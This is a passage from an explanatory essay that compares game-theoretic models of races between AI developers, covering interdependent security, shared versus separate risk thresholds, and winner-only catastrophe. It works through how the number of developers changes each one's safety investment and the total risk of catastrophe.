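Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, proved that the same kind of trap exists when protection is a yes-or-no choice. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs, when bags that it receives from other airlines go unscreened. On any trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that blows up one of its own planes, at a loss of 1,000. Screening costs 185 per trip and removes that danger. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that it passes on a bomb. These probabilities are far too high for real flights and serve only to make the arithmetic easy. The airline's expected costs are:

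| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 200 in expected losses if the other airline screens. If the other doesn't, it saves only 180, because without screening, a fifth of the bombs transferred from the other airline would hit a plane that a bomb in its own baggage would destroy anyway. Screening costs 185, so it is worthwhile for each airline only if the other screens too. Both are better off if both screen, at a cost of 185 each, than if neither does, at an expected loss of 280 each. But if neither screens, neither gains by being the only one to start.

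The cost of screening determines what kind of problem the airlines have. Below 180, both screen. Between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, so they have a coordination problem. Between 200 and 280, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because neither screens although both would gain if both did. Kunreuther and Heal also show that identical airlines never divide into some that screen and some that don't. If screening is worth the cost to one airline while others are unprotected, it must also be worth the cost to those others, because each of them has one fewer unprotected airline around it.

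The number of airlines makes almost no difference, because a bomb destroys only one plane and each airline is less likely to receive it when there are more of them. With ten airlines, there are two equilibria when security costs between about 181 and 200. But in a computer network, an intruder who gets into one unprotected computer can damage all the others. With the same probabilities, protecting one computer when no other is protected is worth $200\times0.9^{\,n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of computers. This is 180 with two computers, 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty. The value approaches zero as the network grows, so for any positive cost, a large enough network has an equilibrium in which nobody protects their computer.

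An AI catastrophe that harms every developer is much more like the network than the airlines, and the shrinking term, $0.9^{\,n-1}$, has the same role as $\sigma^{N-1}$. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to events that can happen only once, such as the extinction of a species. It also applies the theory to companies in which any one division can bankrupt the whole firm. Barings, a long-established British merchant bank, collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch, and careful managers elsewhere in the bank could not prevent it.

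That paper lets the members of a group differ, which offers a way out of the trap. In a network of three computers, suppose one has a 50% chance of infecting the others and the other two have a 10% chance each. Protection costs 85, but it is worth only 45 to the owner of each safer machine while no other machine is protected. Once the most dangerous machine is protected, protection is worth 90 to each of these owners, so both buy it. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. Once everyone is protected, nobody has an incentive to remove the protection, according to Wharton Magazine's account of the work. Identical developers offer no such obvious target, since each has as much influence as any other.

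AI developers could all abandon fatalism and still invest well below the joint optimum in safety. In the airline example, screening completely removes the danger from an airline's own bags, so when it costs less than 200, the equilibrium in which everyone screens is also the best outcome for the group. AI developers instead choose how much safety to buy, and each counts only its own stake when deciding.

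In some other activities, one party's investment gives others less reason to invest. Heal and Kunreuther point out that this is true of vaccination, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people has less to gain from a vaccine. They find the same pattern in research whose results others can use. Safety research that developers publish might therefore lead rivals to do less of their own, even if a developer's safety work on its own system leads them to do more.

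### Why fatalistic developers might still race

The current AI industry looks nothing like the zero-safety equilibrium, in which nobody invests in anything. It is closer to a different form of fatalism, in which firms race even though achieving advanced AI has negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a critical number of firms. Dziuda explains to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

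The earlier example, with 9 units of safety and 5 of performance, shows how this can happen. Two developers at those levels each expect a payoff of 0.075. If a third joins at the same levels, the chance that all survive falls to 72.9%, and each now expects $0.243-0.271-0.14=-0.168$. All three would prefer that nobody built the technology, which would give each of them zero. But a developer that quits alone still faces a 19% risk from the other two and expects $-0.19$, so it does slightly better by staying, even though that raises the total risk from 19% to 27%.

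*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return. It argues that even a small chance of controlling the technology is better than the second mover's zero chance. This argument depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If a developer that came second still earned a reasonable share, it would lose less by slowing down.

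Great danger also need not lead to this kind of fatalism. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any time, and they face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced system is ahead of what existing safety methods can handle. A higher risk makes it easier for them to sustain a slower pace, because both stand to lose their future profits. Racing forever can still be an equilibrium, and for some discount rates it is the only one from certain starting points. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other pause while their systems are moderately ahead of safety, and race once the systems are far ahead. Each further step ahead of safety adds no more danger than the one before, so restraint is easiest to sustain before the gap becomes wide.

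## Which effect is larger as developers are added?

Each new developer adds competition for the prize and another possible source of catastrophe. Comparing these two effects requires knowing how much safety and performance developers would choose if each chose freely. Under this formula, identical developers that buy any safety all buy the same amounts of safety and performance. The relevant outcome is therefore a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which all developers make the same choice and none can gain by changing its choice alone.

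At such an equilibrium, the last unit of performance is worth exactly what it costs, and so is the last unit of safety:

$$\sigma^{N}\,\frac{N-1}{N^{2}p}=r\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^{N-1}\,\sigma'(s)\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)=r.$$

The performance condition multiplies a developer's marginal reward in the contest by the chance that everyone survives. The safety condition sets the value of one more unit of safety equal to its cost.

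Performance, $p$, doesn't appear in the safety condition, so we can solve for safety first and then use it to find performance. Developers invest more in performance when they are more likely to survive and collect the prize, but a stronger reward for performance doesn't change how much they invest in safety. The contest affects safety only by reducing the share of the prize that each developer stands to lose.

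In the graphs in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two developers buy more safety and more performance when safety becomes cheaper to produce. When performance becomes cheaper, they buy more performance but the same amount of safety. The post attributes this to competition, since a developer that spent its savings on safety would protect its rival while falling behind it. That may be true of real companies, but the result follows from the formula without that explanation, because the price of performance does not appear in the safety condition.

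The running example can be solved with a pocket calculator, but Jensen and colleagues could not find a general solution for their fuller model, in which a more capable system may cost more to make safe. For that model, their program starts from a guess at each developer's choice, replaces each choice with the best response to the others' previous choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They checked their claims at a finite number of parameter settings, so they call them robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

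### Two developers

With two developers, each has a stake of 1.5, and the safety condition is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}\times\frac{1}{(1+s)^2}\times 1.5=0.01,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1+s)^3=150\,s.$$

At 10 units of safety, the left side of the second equation is 1,331 and the right side is 1,500, so more safety is still worth buying. At 11 units, the sides are 1,728 and 1,650, so 11 is too many. The sides are equal at about 10.7 units. Each developer then has a failure probability of 1/11.7, or 8.5%. The chance that both survive is 83.7%, so the total risk is 16.3%. Putting 0.837 into the performance condition gives $0.837/(4p)=0.01$, so each developer buys 20.9 units of performance.

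The equation also has a solution at about 0.007 units of safety, where both developers are almost certain to fail. It isn't an equilibrium, because either developer would do better to spend nothing. With seven developers, the corresponding solution is an equilibrium, though an unstable one, and each has about a 36% chance of failing. If everyone became slightly safer, each would want to be safer still, until they reached the other solution. The figures below all use that safer solution.

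### From one developer to seven

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of each | 13.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Failure probability of each | 7.1% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| Total risk | 7.1% | 16.3% | 26.1% | 46.4% | 69.3% |
| Total risk if each were as careful as a lone developer | 7.1% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% |
| Total risk at the joint optimum | 7.1% | 11.6% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 24.8% |

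Developers become less careful as their number grows, and this doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Each added developer shrinks the others' share of the prize and is one more rival that might fail. Both changes lower the value of safety to each developer, whatever the size of $d$ and for any safety curve with diminishing returns.

With five developers, full cooperation on safety would lower the total risk from 46.4% to 20.5%. That would reverse about two thirds of the increase caused by going from one developer to five, but the risk would still be almost three times that of a lone developer. Even fully cooperating developers would accept the rest of the increase, because they would spend more to remove it than they would gain.

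### How much comes from counting and how much from incentives?

Going from one developer to five raises the total risk by 39.3 percentage points. If each of the five had kept the lone developer's 7.1% failure probability, the total risk would be 30.7%. By this reckoning, 23.6 points of the increase come from having more developers that could fail, and 15.7 come from weaker incentives to invest in safety.

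Each developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its stake is smaller and because the others might fail. If its stake fell from 2 to 1.2 but it could count on the other four not to fail, each developer would choose a failure probability of 9.1%, and the total risk would be 38.0%. The possibility that the others will fail discourages investment further and raises the total risk to 46.4%.

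The split changes if the effect of incentives is calculated first. A lone developer as careless as each of the five would have a failure probability of 11.7%, 4.6 points more than it would choose for itself. Going from one such developer to five adds another 34.6 points. The number of developers therefore accounts for 88% of the increase when incentives come first and 60% when they come second, because carelessness adds more risk with five developers than with one.

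Gan has the same difficulty working out how much of the racing comes from the contest and how much comes from each laboratory counting only part of the hazard it adds. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between three racing laboratories and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed after the other cause. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, so each cause has a much larger effect when the other is present.

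The expected number of developers that fail, $Nq$, avoids the problem because its two factors are the same in whichever order they are multiplied. It rises about 8.3-fold, from 0.071 with one developer to 0.59 with five. The number of developers has the larger effect here, contributing a factor of 5, while each developer's lower safety contributes a factor of about 1.7.

In other models, the effect of incentives can be larger. In the main version of Gan's model, extra laboratories add no danger of their own, but incentives still raise the risk from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Four laboratories would go faster still if the model did not limit capability research to 95% of their computing power. A common rule holds the risk at about 6% however many laboratories there are. The conclusion that full cooperation leaves more risk than a lone developer therefore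 depends on the assumption that every developer brings its own danger.

### Performance falls while risk rises

If the contest were driving the increase in risk, one would expect performance to rise along with it.

| Number of developers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of each | 20.9 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Total performance | 41.8 | 49.3 | 42.9 | 26.3 |
| Safety as a share of each one's spending | 34% | 36% | 47% | 59% |
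| Expected payoff of each | −0.06 | −0.27 | −0.52 | −0.74 |

As the number of developers grows from two to five, each developer's performance falls by more than half. Total performance rises slightly and then returns almost to its starting level, while total risk nearly triples.

The aggregate marginal reward rises from 0.024 to 0.093 over the same range. In equilibrium it equals $Nr/\sigma^N$, so it rises because there are more developers and because survival is less likely. Each developer stops buying performance while another unit would still bring a large reward if everyone survived. The higher reward here results from the greater risk, so it can't be the cause of that risk.

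Suppose a random draw awarded the prize, with equal chances for all five developers regardless of how capable their systems were. No developer would spend anything on performance, but the safety condition would be the same, and the total risk would still be 46.4%.

The same lottery has a very different effect in Gan's model of three laboratories, where it cuts risk from 75% to 12%. Going faster is itself dangerous in that model, because a laboratory that hurries reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. In the running example, performance harms nobody, apart from taking customers from rivals. How much the contest matters for safety therefore depends mostly on whether competing takes things like time or money away from safety. If it doesn't, even a fierce contest only wastes resources.

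In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competition leaves developers with less money. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, each firm puts a smaller share of its resources into safety as more firms enter. In the running example, however, safety's share of spending rises from 34% with two developers to 59% with seven, because developers cut both kinds of spending but cut performance faster. An outsider who judged the companies by that share would think they were becoming more responsible, while the total risk rose from 16% to 69%.

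### Why safety collapses with eight developers

With eight developers, the safety condition has no solution. To see why, it helps to write the value of another unit of safety in terms of the common failure probability, $q$. For this safety curve, $\sigma'$ equals $q^2$, so the value is

$$q^2(1-q)^{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right).$$

When everyone is very safe, $q^2$ is tiny because little danger is left to remove, and when everyone is very unsafe, $(1-q)^{N-1}$ is tiny because somebody else will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Safety is therefore worth most to a developer at an intermediate point, $q=2/(N+1)$. An equilibrium with positive safety can exist only if the value of safety there is at least its unit cost of 0.01.

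The highest value is 0.22 with two developers, 0.026 with five and 0.0127 with seven. With eight it is 0.0096, so there is no common level of safety at which the last unit is worth its cost to a developer, and the only remaining equilibrium is zero safety.

Suppose eight developers each start with the lone developer's 13.1 units of safety. Each one's best response is to cut to 7.2. Once all of them have done that, the best response falls to 5.7, then 5.0, then 4.6. The cuts become smaller for a while, but they continue until every developer reaches zero.

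With fewer than eight developers, the zero-safety equilibrium persists only because each developer expects the others to invest nothing, so an agreement to start investing together would end it. With eight, developers would abandon the agreed levels as soon as each could choose for itself again, so the agreement would have to be binding.

The result is worse for AI developers than for the computer networks Kunreuther and Heal studied. In their example, a protected computer poses no danger to the others. If all the other owners have protection, an owner's own protection is worth as much in a network of fifty as in a network of two, so universal protection can last in a network of any size. AI developers in the formula can never make their systems completely safe, so even careful rivals lower the value of a developer's own care.

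The results change little if developers that spend nothing have an even chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The highest value of safety is the same as before, and a group of eight still stops spending on it, with a total risk of 99.6% instead of 100%.

The lack of an exit option matters more. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model doesn't let developers enter or fully leave the competition, and that it is probably a poor description of situations in which they would prefer to produce nothing. In the formula, a developer with no safety causes a catastrophe even if it also has no performance, whereas a real developer that built nothing would not cause one.

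Suppose instead that a developer can close down and so remove the risk it creates. With two developers, each expects a payoff of −0.06 if it stays. If one leaves, the other becomes a lone developer with a 7.1% probability of failure, so the one that left expects −0.07, and staying is slightly better. With three developers, each expects −0.27 if it stays and −0.16 if it leaves, so it does better to leave. The three developers with 9 units of safety and 5 of performance preferred to stay because they were spending so little on performance, whereas at the equilibrium for three, each buys 16.4 units of performance.

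With a safe exit, the running example would therefore never keep more than two developers for long. The figures for three or more, including the total risks of 46% and 69%, describe developers that would all be better off leaving but can't or won't. Real companies might have many reasons to stay that the formula omits, including investors and a belief that their own system will be the safest.

### A different safety curve

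All these figures use the survival chance $s/(1+s)$, which makes a high chance of survival expensive because halving a small failure probability requires roughly doubling the safety level $s$.

The main alternative is $1-e^{-s}$. Each unit of safety then removes about 63% of the remaining failure probability, so halving that probability always takes 0.69 more units. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests an exponential curve of this kind for an extension of its model, with an exponent that grows with time and with investment in safety research.

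With the exponential curve, the last unit of safety reduces the failure probability by $q$ instead of $q^2$. A lone developer therefore chooses $q=r/(1+d)$, which is 0.5%, compared with 7.1% on the original curve. This takes 5.3 units of safety, less than half as many as before. The first three rows below keep the original curve and vary the loss, $d$, and the last row uses the exponential curve.

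| Total risk by number of developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Safety collapses from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve, $d=1$ | 7.1% | 16.3% | 46.4% | 100% | 8 developers |
| Original curve, $d=0$ | 10.0% | 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 4 developers |
| Original curve, $d=10$ | 3.0% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 31.7% | 24 developers |
| Exponential curve, $d=1$ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 39 developers |

In every row, the risk rises and developers become less careful as their number grows. With five developers and the same loss of 1, the risk is 46% or 4%, depending on a curve that economists chose mainly for convenience. But the proportional increase is no smaller with the exponential curve, where five developers are about 8 times as dangerous as one, compared with 6.6 times with the earlier curve.

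The effect of cooperation also depends on the curve. With the exponential curve, the joint optimum for five developers has a total risk of 0.84%, which is slightly above the lone developer's 0.5% and a fifth of what the five would choose separately. When safety is cheap to improve, developers could remove most of the risk that comes from their number by agreeing to cooperate.

The number of developers at which safety investment collapses depends on the curve and the model's parameters. Developers keep investing in safety until there are roughly $0.74\sqrt{d/r}$ of them with the original curve, or roughly $0.37\,d/r$ with the exponential curve, provided that $d$ isn't close to zero. If safety cost a hundredth as much, the limit would rise about tenfold with the original curve and a hundredfold with the exponential one. Without measurements of the curve and the cost, the model can't be used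 to judge whether an industry of four or eight companies is near the limit.

### How much developers stand to lose

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* finds that two developers steadily increase their safety as the loss from a catastrophe rises for both. The rows for the original curve show the same pattern, and they also show that the size of the loss affects why additional developers are dangerous.

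If each developer would lose 10 in a catastrophe, it chooses a failure probability of 3.0% when alone and 3.4% when there are five. The increase is small because its share of the prize is not a large part of its stake and its rivals are fairly safe. If all five kept the 3.0% probability, the total risk would still rise from 3.0% to 14.2%. Weaker incentives add only another 1.5 points.

If developers would lose nothing beyond the prize ($d=0$), each one's failure probability rises from 10% when alone to 22% when there are three. Going from one developer to three while holding each one's failure probability at 10% raises the total risk from 10% to 27%, and weaker incentives then raise it to 53%. The incentives weaken because each developer has only a third of the prize to protect, and there is a 40% chance that a rival will destroy it whatever the developer does. When the effects are measured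 in this order, the developers' reactions add more risk than the increase in their number does. The assumption that $d=0$ also best fits executives who don't believe in the danger.

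## How does the answer change if only the winner or the most reckless developer matters?

In the running example, any developer can cause the catastrophe, and their failures are independent. Some models of AI races instead assume that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, because nobody deploys a system that came second. Others assume that every system becomes dangerous at the same unknown point, so the outcome depends on whichever developer goes furthest.

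We can apply all three rules to the running example without changing anything else. For the winner-only rule, let a developer's chance of winning be its share of total performance. For the shared danger, suppose every system needs the same unknown amount of safety, and $s/(1+s)$ is the chance that $s$ units are enough. A catastrophe then occurs exactly when the least careful developer has too little safety.

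| Who can cause the catastrophe | Any developer | Only the winner | The least careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of each of two developers | 8.5% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Total risk with two | 16.3% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Failure probability of each of three developers | 9.6% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Total risk with three | 26.1% | 12.2% | 8.7% |

A lone developer chooses 7.1% under every rule. Developers are least careful when only the winner matters, because the losers' safety spending turns out to be wasted. The last unit of safety is then worth $\sigma'(s)(1+d)/N$ to a developer, and each developer's failure probability grows with the square root of N. But with three developers, the total risk is less than half of what it is when any developer's failure is a catastrophe, because only the winner's system can cause one.

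When the risk depends only on the least careful developer, safety is a weakest-link problem, so it has many equilibria. The table shows the safest one, in which risk barely rises with N. Each developer's share of the prize still shrinks as N grows, but if its own safety is enough to prevent a catastrophe, so is everyone else's, and it has no reason to fear that a rival's carelessness will waste its effort.

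Adding developers increases risk under each rule here, though by very different amounts. We would also have to change the cost of safety in the model for more developers to make the world safer.

### One threshold for everyone

Polborn introduces his model with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the calculated chance of this was above about three in a million. Germany had a bomb project too, but the two projects shared the same underlying risk, because if the atmosphere could survive an explosion of a given size, it could survive one whoever set it off.

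In the model, each developer chooses a level of recklessness, $x$, which is how few restrictions it puts on its technology. A catastrophe happens if anyone's $x$ reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance. $F(x)$ is the chance that the critical level is no higher than $x$. If there is no catastrophe, the developers enter a contest like the one in the running example, but with recklessness raised to a power $\alpha$ in place of performance. The winner gets $\pi$ and the others get nothing. In a catastrophe, everyone loses 1.

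Restraint costs no money in this model. A developer pays for it with a weaker product and a smaller chance of winning.

When only the most reckless developer matters, all developers end up equally reckless. Suppose one chooses a recklessness of 0.3 and a rival chooses 0.5. The more cautious developer can move up to 0.5 and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger, because the rival has already set the danger at that level. This is true even if the two value the prize very differently, so the developer that values the prize most determines how reckless everyone is.

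Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to recklessness. If $\alpha=3$ and two developers each value the prize at a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, his formula gives a total risk of 6.7%. If one of them instead values the prize as much as the loss, the total risk is 33%. The cautious developer faces that risk too, and holding back would only lower its own chance of winning.

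A common level $x$ can be an equilibrium only if nobody wants to go slightly further, which requires

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\pi}{1+\pi/N}\;\le\;\varepsilon(x).$$

The right side is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when recklessness rises by 1%. If a 1% rise takes the chance of survival from 80% to 79.2%, the elasticity is 1. The left side compares the prize a developer can expect to gain by being 1% more reckless against its stake in survival, $1+\pi/N$.

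The left side is $\alpha$ times the ratio of reward to stake from the separate comparison of performance with survival. As before, two developers are the worst case if the prize is worth less than the loss, and two and three are equally bad if the prize and the loss are equal. In this model, adding competitors beyond two therefore makes everyone more careful or leaves their level of care unchanged.

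A single developer has nobody to beat, so it chooses a level that it knows to be completely safe. All the danger therefore comes from having a rival. If $\alpha$ is 30, a developer that is 10% more reckless than its only rival wins about 95% of the time. Two developers that value the prize at just a tenth of the loss then accept a 42% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 32% with five developers and 21% with ten.

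These results describe the safest equilibrium. All developers being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because a developer that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. The argument for expecting the safest equilibrium comes from an older theory of public goods.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out the weakest-link rule that Varian later applied to computer systems. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, explain that theory predicts the least free-riding under this rule, since nobody can rely on others to do the work. According to Polborn, Hirshleifer also argued that people would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium. Taking turns would help them do so, as it did with the other weakest-link problems.

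Restraint in Polborn's model is a weakest-link good, because the least restrained developer determines how safe everyone is. In Varian's weakest-link case, the best equilibrium for identical people was also the best outcome for the group. Polborn's contest removes much of this reason for optimism, because each developer gains something from having slightly less restraint than the rest. If they could all agree to stay at a completely safe level, each would have the same chance of winning as before and none of the risk, but they can't reach that outcome by acting separately.

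Uncertainty can also lead to inefficient outcomes in a weakest-link problem without any contest. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg model people who know their own costs of contributing but not each other's. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

### What if every developer has its own threshold?

In Polborn's model, more competitors are safer because developers take more care as their number grows and adding a developer doesn't add another source of danger. He doesn't consider separate thresholds, but his model is easy to extend by keeping the payoffs and letting each developer draw its own threshold independently.

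Suppose the hazard is constant and equal to 1. A developer that has not yet reached its critical level then faces the same danger from each further small step, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-x}$. Let $\alpha=1$, and let the prize be worth as much as the loss. With a shared threshold, the chance that everyone survives is $e^{-x}$ if all choose $x$. With separate thresholds, it is $e^{-Nx}$. In either case, one developer's extra recklessness stops being worthwhile when

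$$\frac{N-1}{N^2x}=1+\frac{1}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{N-1}{N(N+1)}.$$

The left side is the extra share of the prize a developer gains from another unit of recklessness, and the right side is the developer's stake. Both matter only if nobody has already caused a catastrophe, so the probability of this cancels out, whichever kind of threshold applies.

| Number of developers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
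|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness of each | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| Total risk, one shared threshold | 15.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| Total risk, separate thresholds | 28.3% | 39.3% | 48.7% | 55.9% |

When there are ten developers instead of two, each is half as reckless. If they share a threshold, the total risk is also about half as high. If each has its own, the total risk is twice as high, because the number of developers that could fail grows faster than each developer's recklessness falls. Someone who observed only how carefully each developer behaved couldn't tell the two cases apart.

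The comparison can make a shared threshold look safer than it is, because the table uses its safest equilibrium. With separate thresholds, there is only one symmetric equilibrium, since any developer that has been too reckless can lower the total risk by holding back, and will do so. With a shared threshold, one developer holding back doesn't lower the risk unless the others do too. If the developers' maximum recklessness is 1, they could all get stuck there, with a 63% risk of catastrophe, which is worse than the outcome with any number of separate thresholds.

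Developers with separate thresholds become more careful as their number grows from three to ten, whereas in the running example they become less careful and then stop buying safety altogether. This is because a unit of safety in the running example costs 0.01 even if a rival then causes a catastrophe and makes the purchase pointless. With separate thresholds, a developer gives up part of its chance at the prize to be safer, and that chance would have been worthless anyway if a rival failed. Expecting others to fail therefore reduces what a developer loses by being careful as much as what it gains, so it doesn't push developers towards giving up on safety.

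Gan gets a similar result when each laboratory in his model adds a fixed amount of danger. With his baseline prize, each laboratory has exactly the same incentive to go fast whether there are two or five, so it would choose the same speed. Five laboratories would still produce two and a half times as much cumulative hazard as two.

### Only the winner's safety counts

The winner-only rule comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team is assigned a capability uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that this goes well equals the winner's safety level, so the other teams' safety levels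 don't affect it.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much the teams dislike each other's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of $e=0.4$, which means that, compared with winning, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper also points out that the disaster could be something short of extinction, such as an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, since that would also leave every team with nothing.

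The effect of more teams is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all $n$ teams have safety $s$, and one cuts its safety slightly.

- Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by $\mu$, however many teams there are.
- Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth $es$.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has a chance of $1/n$, a disaster is now more likely by the size of the cut.

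Setting the gain equal to the cost gives $es/\mu=1/n$, so each team's safety is $\mu/(en)$, capped at 1, which is complete safety. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

This reverses Polborn's result because the two models differ in whose failure causes the catastrophe. Polborn's developers always bear the danger they create, while a small increase in strength matters less in a larger field. Armstrong's teams bear the danger they create only if they win. As the field grows, each team becomes more likely to lose, so cutting corners exposes it to less additional danger on average, but the gain in its chance of winning doesn't shrink. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful.

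The capability range, $\mu$, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. At $\mu=4$, the gap between the best and worst possible capability is four times what a team can make up by abandoning safety completely. With that range and $e=0.5$, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
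| Everyone knows everyone's | 12% | 27% | 44% |

When capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth at most 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake. More teams make a narrow lead more likely, so the winner has to take more risk to stay ahead.

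In the middle row, five teams are slightly safer than two, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues discuss. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. The winner of a larger race is likely to be stronger, and therefore safer. But a team of any given capability takes less care when it has more rivals. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 80% safety against one rival and 40% against four.

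With these settings, the exception ends at four teams, where the risk reaches its minimum of 3.1%. By six teams, the risk has more than doubled. Under the formula for this case, it approaches 100% as teams are added, whatever the value of $\mu$, provided that the teams care at all who wins. A policy of adding competitors would work only if someone knew fairly precisely how capable the teams could be and how much the teams knew about each other.

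The winner-only rule also holds only if the race ends once somebody succeeds. Polborn contrasts this with his own model, in which every developer has a product that competes with the others. If the companies that came second and third also released their systems, their safety would matter too, and the numbers in the table would be too low.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources, such as money and computing power, between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less dangerous but delays it. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety, which raises the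 risk of doom once AGI arrives.

A deliberately simple race shows how this can happen. It is much cruder than their model, because it leaves out the timing of AGI. Let a firm's chance of winning be its share of the industry's spending on speed. If it wins, let its failure probability be $z$, the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. The winner gets 1 if all goes well, and everyone loses $d$ if it doesn't. With equal firms, each keeps moving resources into speed until

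$$\frac{N-1}{N^2z}\,(1-z)=\frac{1+d}{N}.$$

The left side is the increase in the firm's chance of winning, multiplied by how much more winning is worth to it than a win by an equally safe rival. The right side is the added danger, which matters only if the firm wins. Armstrong's teams make the same tradeoff. With $d=1$, the solution is $z=(N-1)/(3N-1)$.

| Number of firms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
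| Share of the pool spent on speed, and total risk | 20% | 25% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Expected payoff of each firm | 0.20 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Each firm's expected value from the race is positive with two firms, zero with three, and negative with more. In this example, three is therefore the critical market size that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, above which firms race despite a negative expected value.

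The simple race also shows why firms don't leave. If one of five firms drops out, the remaining four spend slightly less on speed, and the total risk falls from 28.6% to 27.3%. The firm that left still faces that risk and has given up its chance of winning, so its expected payoff falls from −0.14 to −0.27. Leaving removes hardly any danger when only the winner can fail, because somebody will still win. In the running example with a safe exit, by contrast, a third developer did better by leaving, since its departure removed one of three possible failures and saved it a lot of money.

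Past the cutoff, firms would prefer that nobody built the technology, but crossing it doesn't by itself cause a jump in risk. In the simple race, the share spent on speed rises smoothly from 20% to 25% to 28.6%. The cutoff in that race is $2+1/d$, which is 12 firms if each would lose a tenth of the prize in a catastrophe, and barely more than two if each would lose ten times the prize. This cutoff is based only on the firms' own losses, so for a public that stands to lose more, the race may have a negative expected value well before the firms reach it.

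In the full model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the same cutoff. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on both safety and capability. Judging a merger or a limit on computing power only by its effect on speed would therefore be a mistake.

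### The three rules compared

How N affects care depends on both which developers have to fail for a catastrophe to happen and what developers give up to be safe, so a rule can have more than one entry below. The results for a shared threshold assume that developers reach the safest equilibrium.

| Rule | Who must fail | What more developers do to each one's care | What they do to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
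| Independent failures | Any one developer | Reduce it when safety costs money. Beyond three developers, increase it when safety costs a share of the prize and the prize is worth no more than the loss. | Raise it in both cases |
| Shared unknown threshold | The most reckless developer | Reduce it slightly when safety costs money. Beyond three developers, increase it when safety costs a share of the prize and the prize is worth no more than the loss. | Raise it slightly when safety costs money, and lower it when safety costs a share of the prize |
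| Winner only | The developer that wins the race | Usually reduce it | Usually raise it, with a limited exception when each team knows only its own capability |

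## Are real developers' failures independent, and is one enough?

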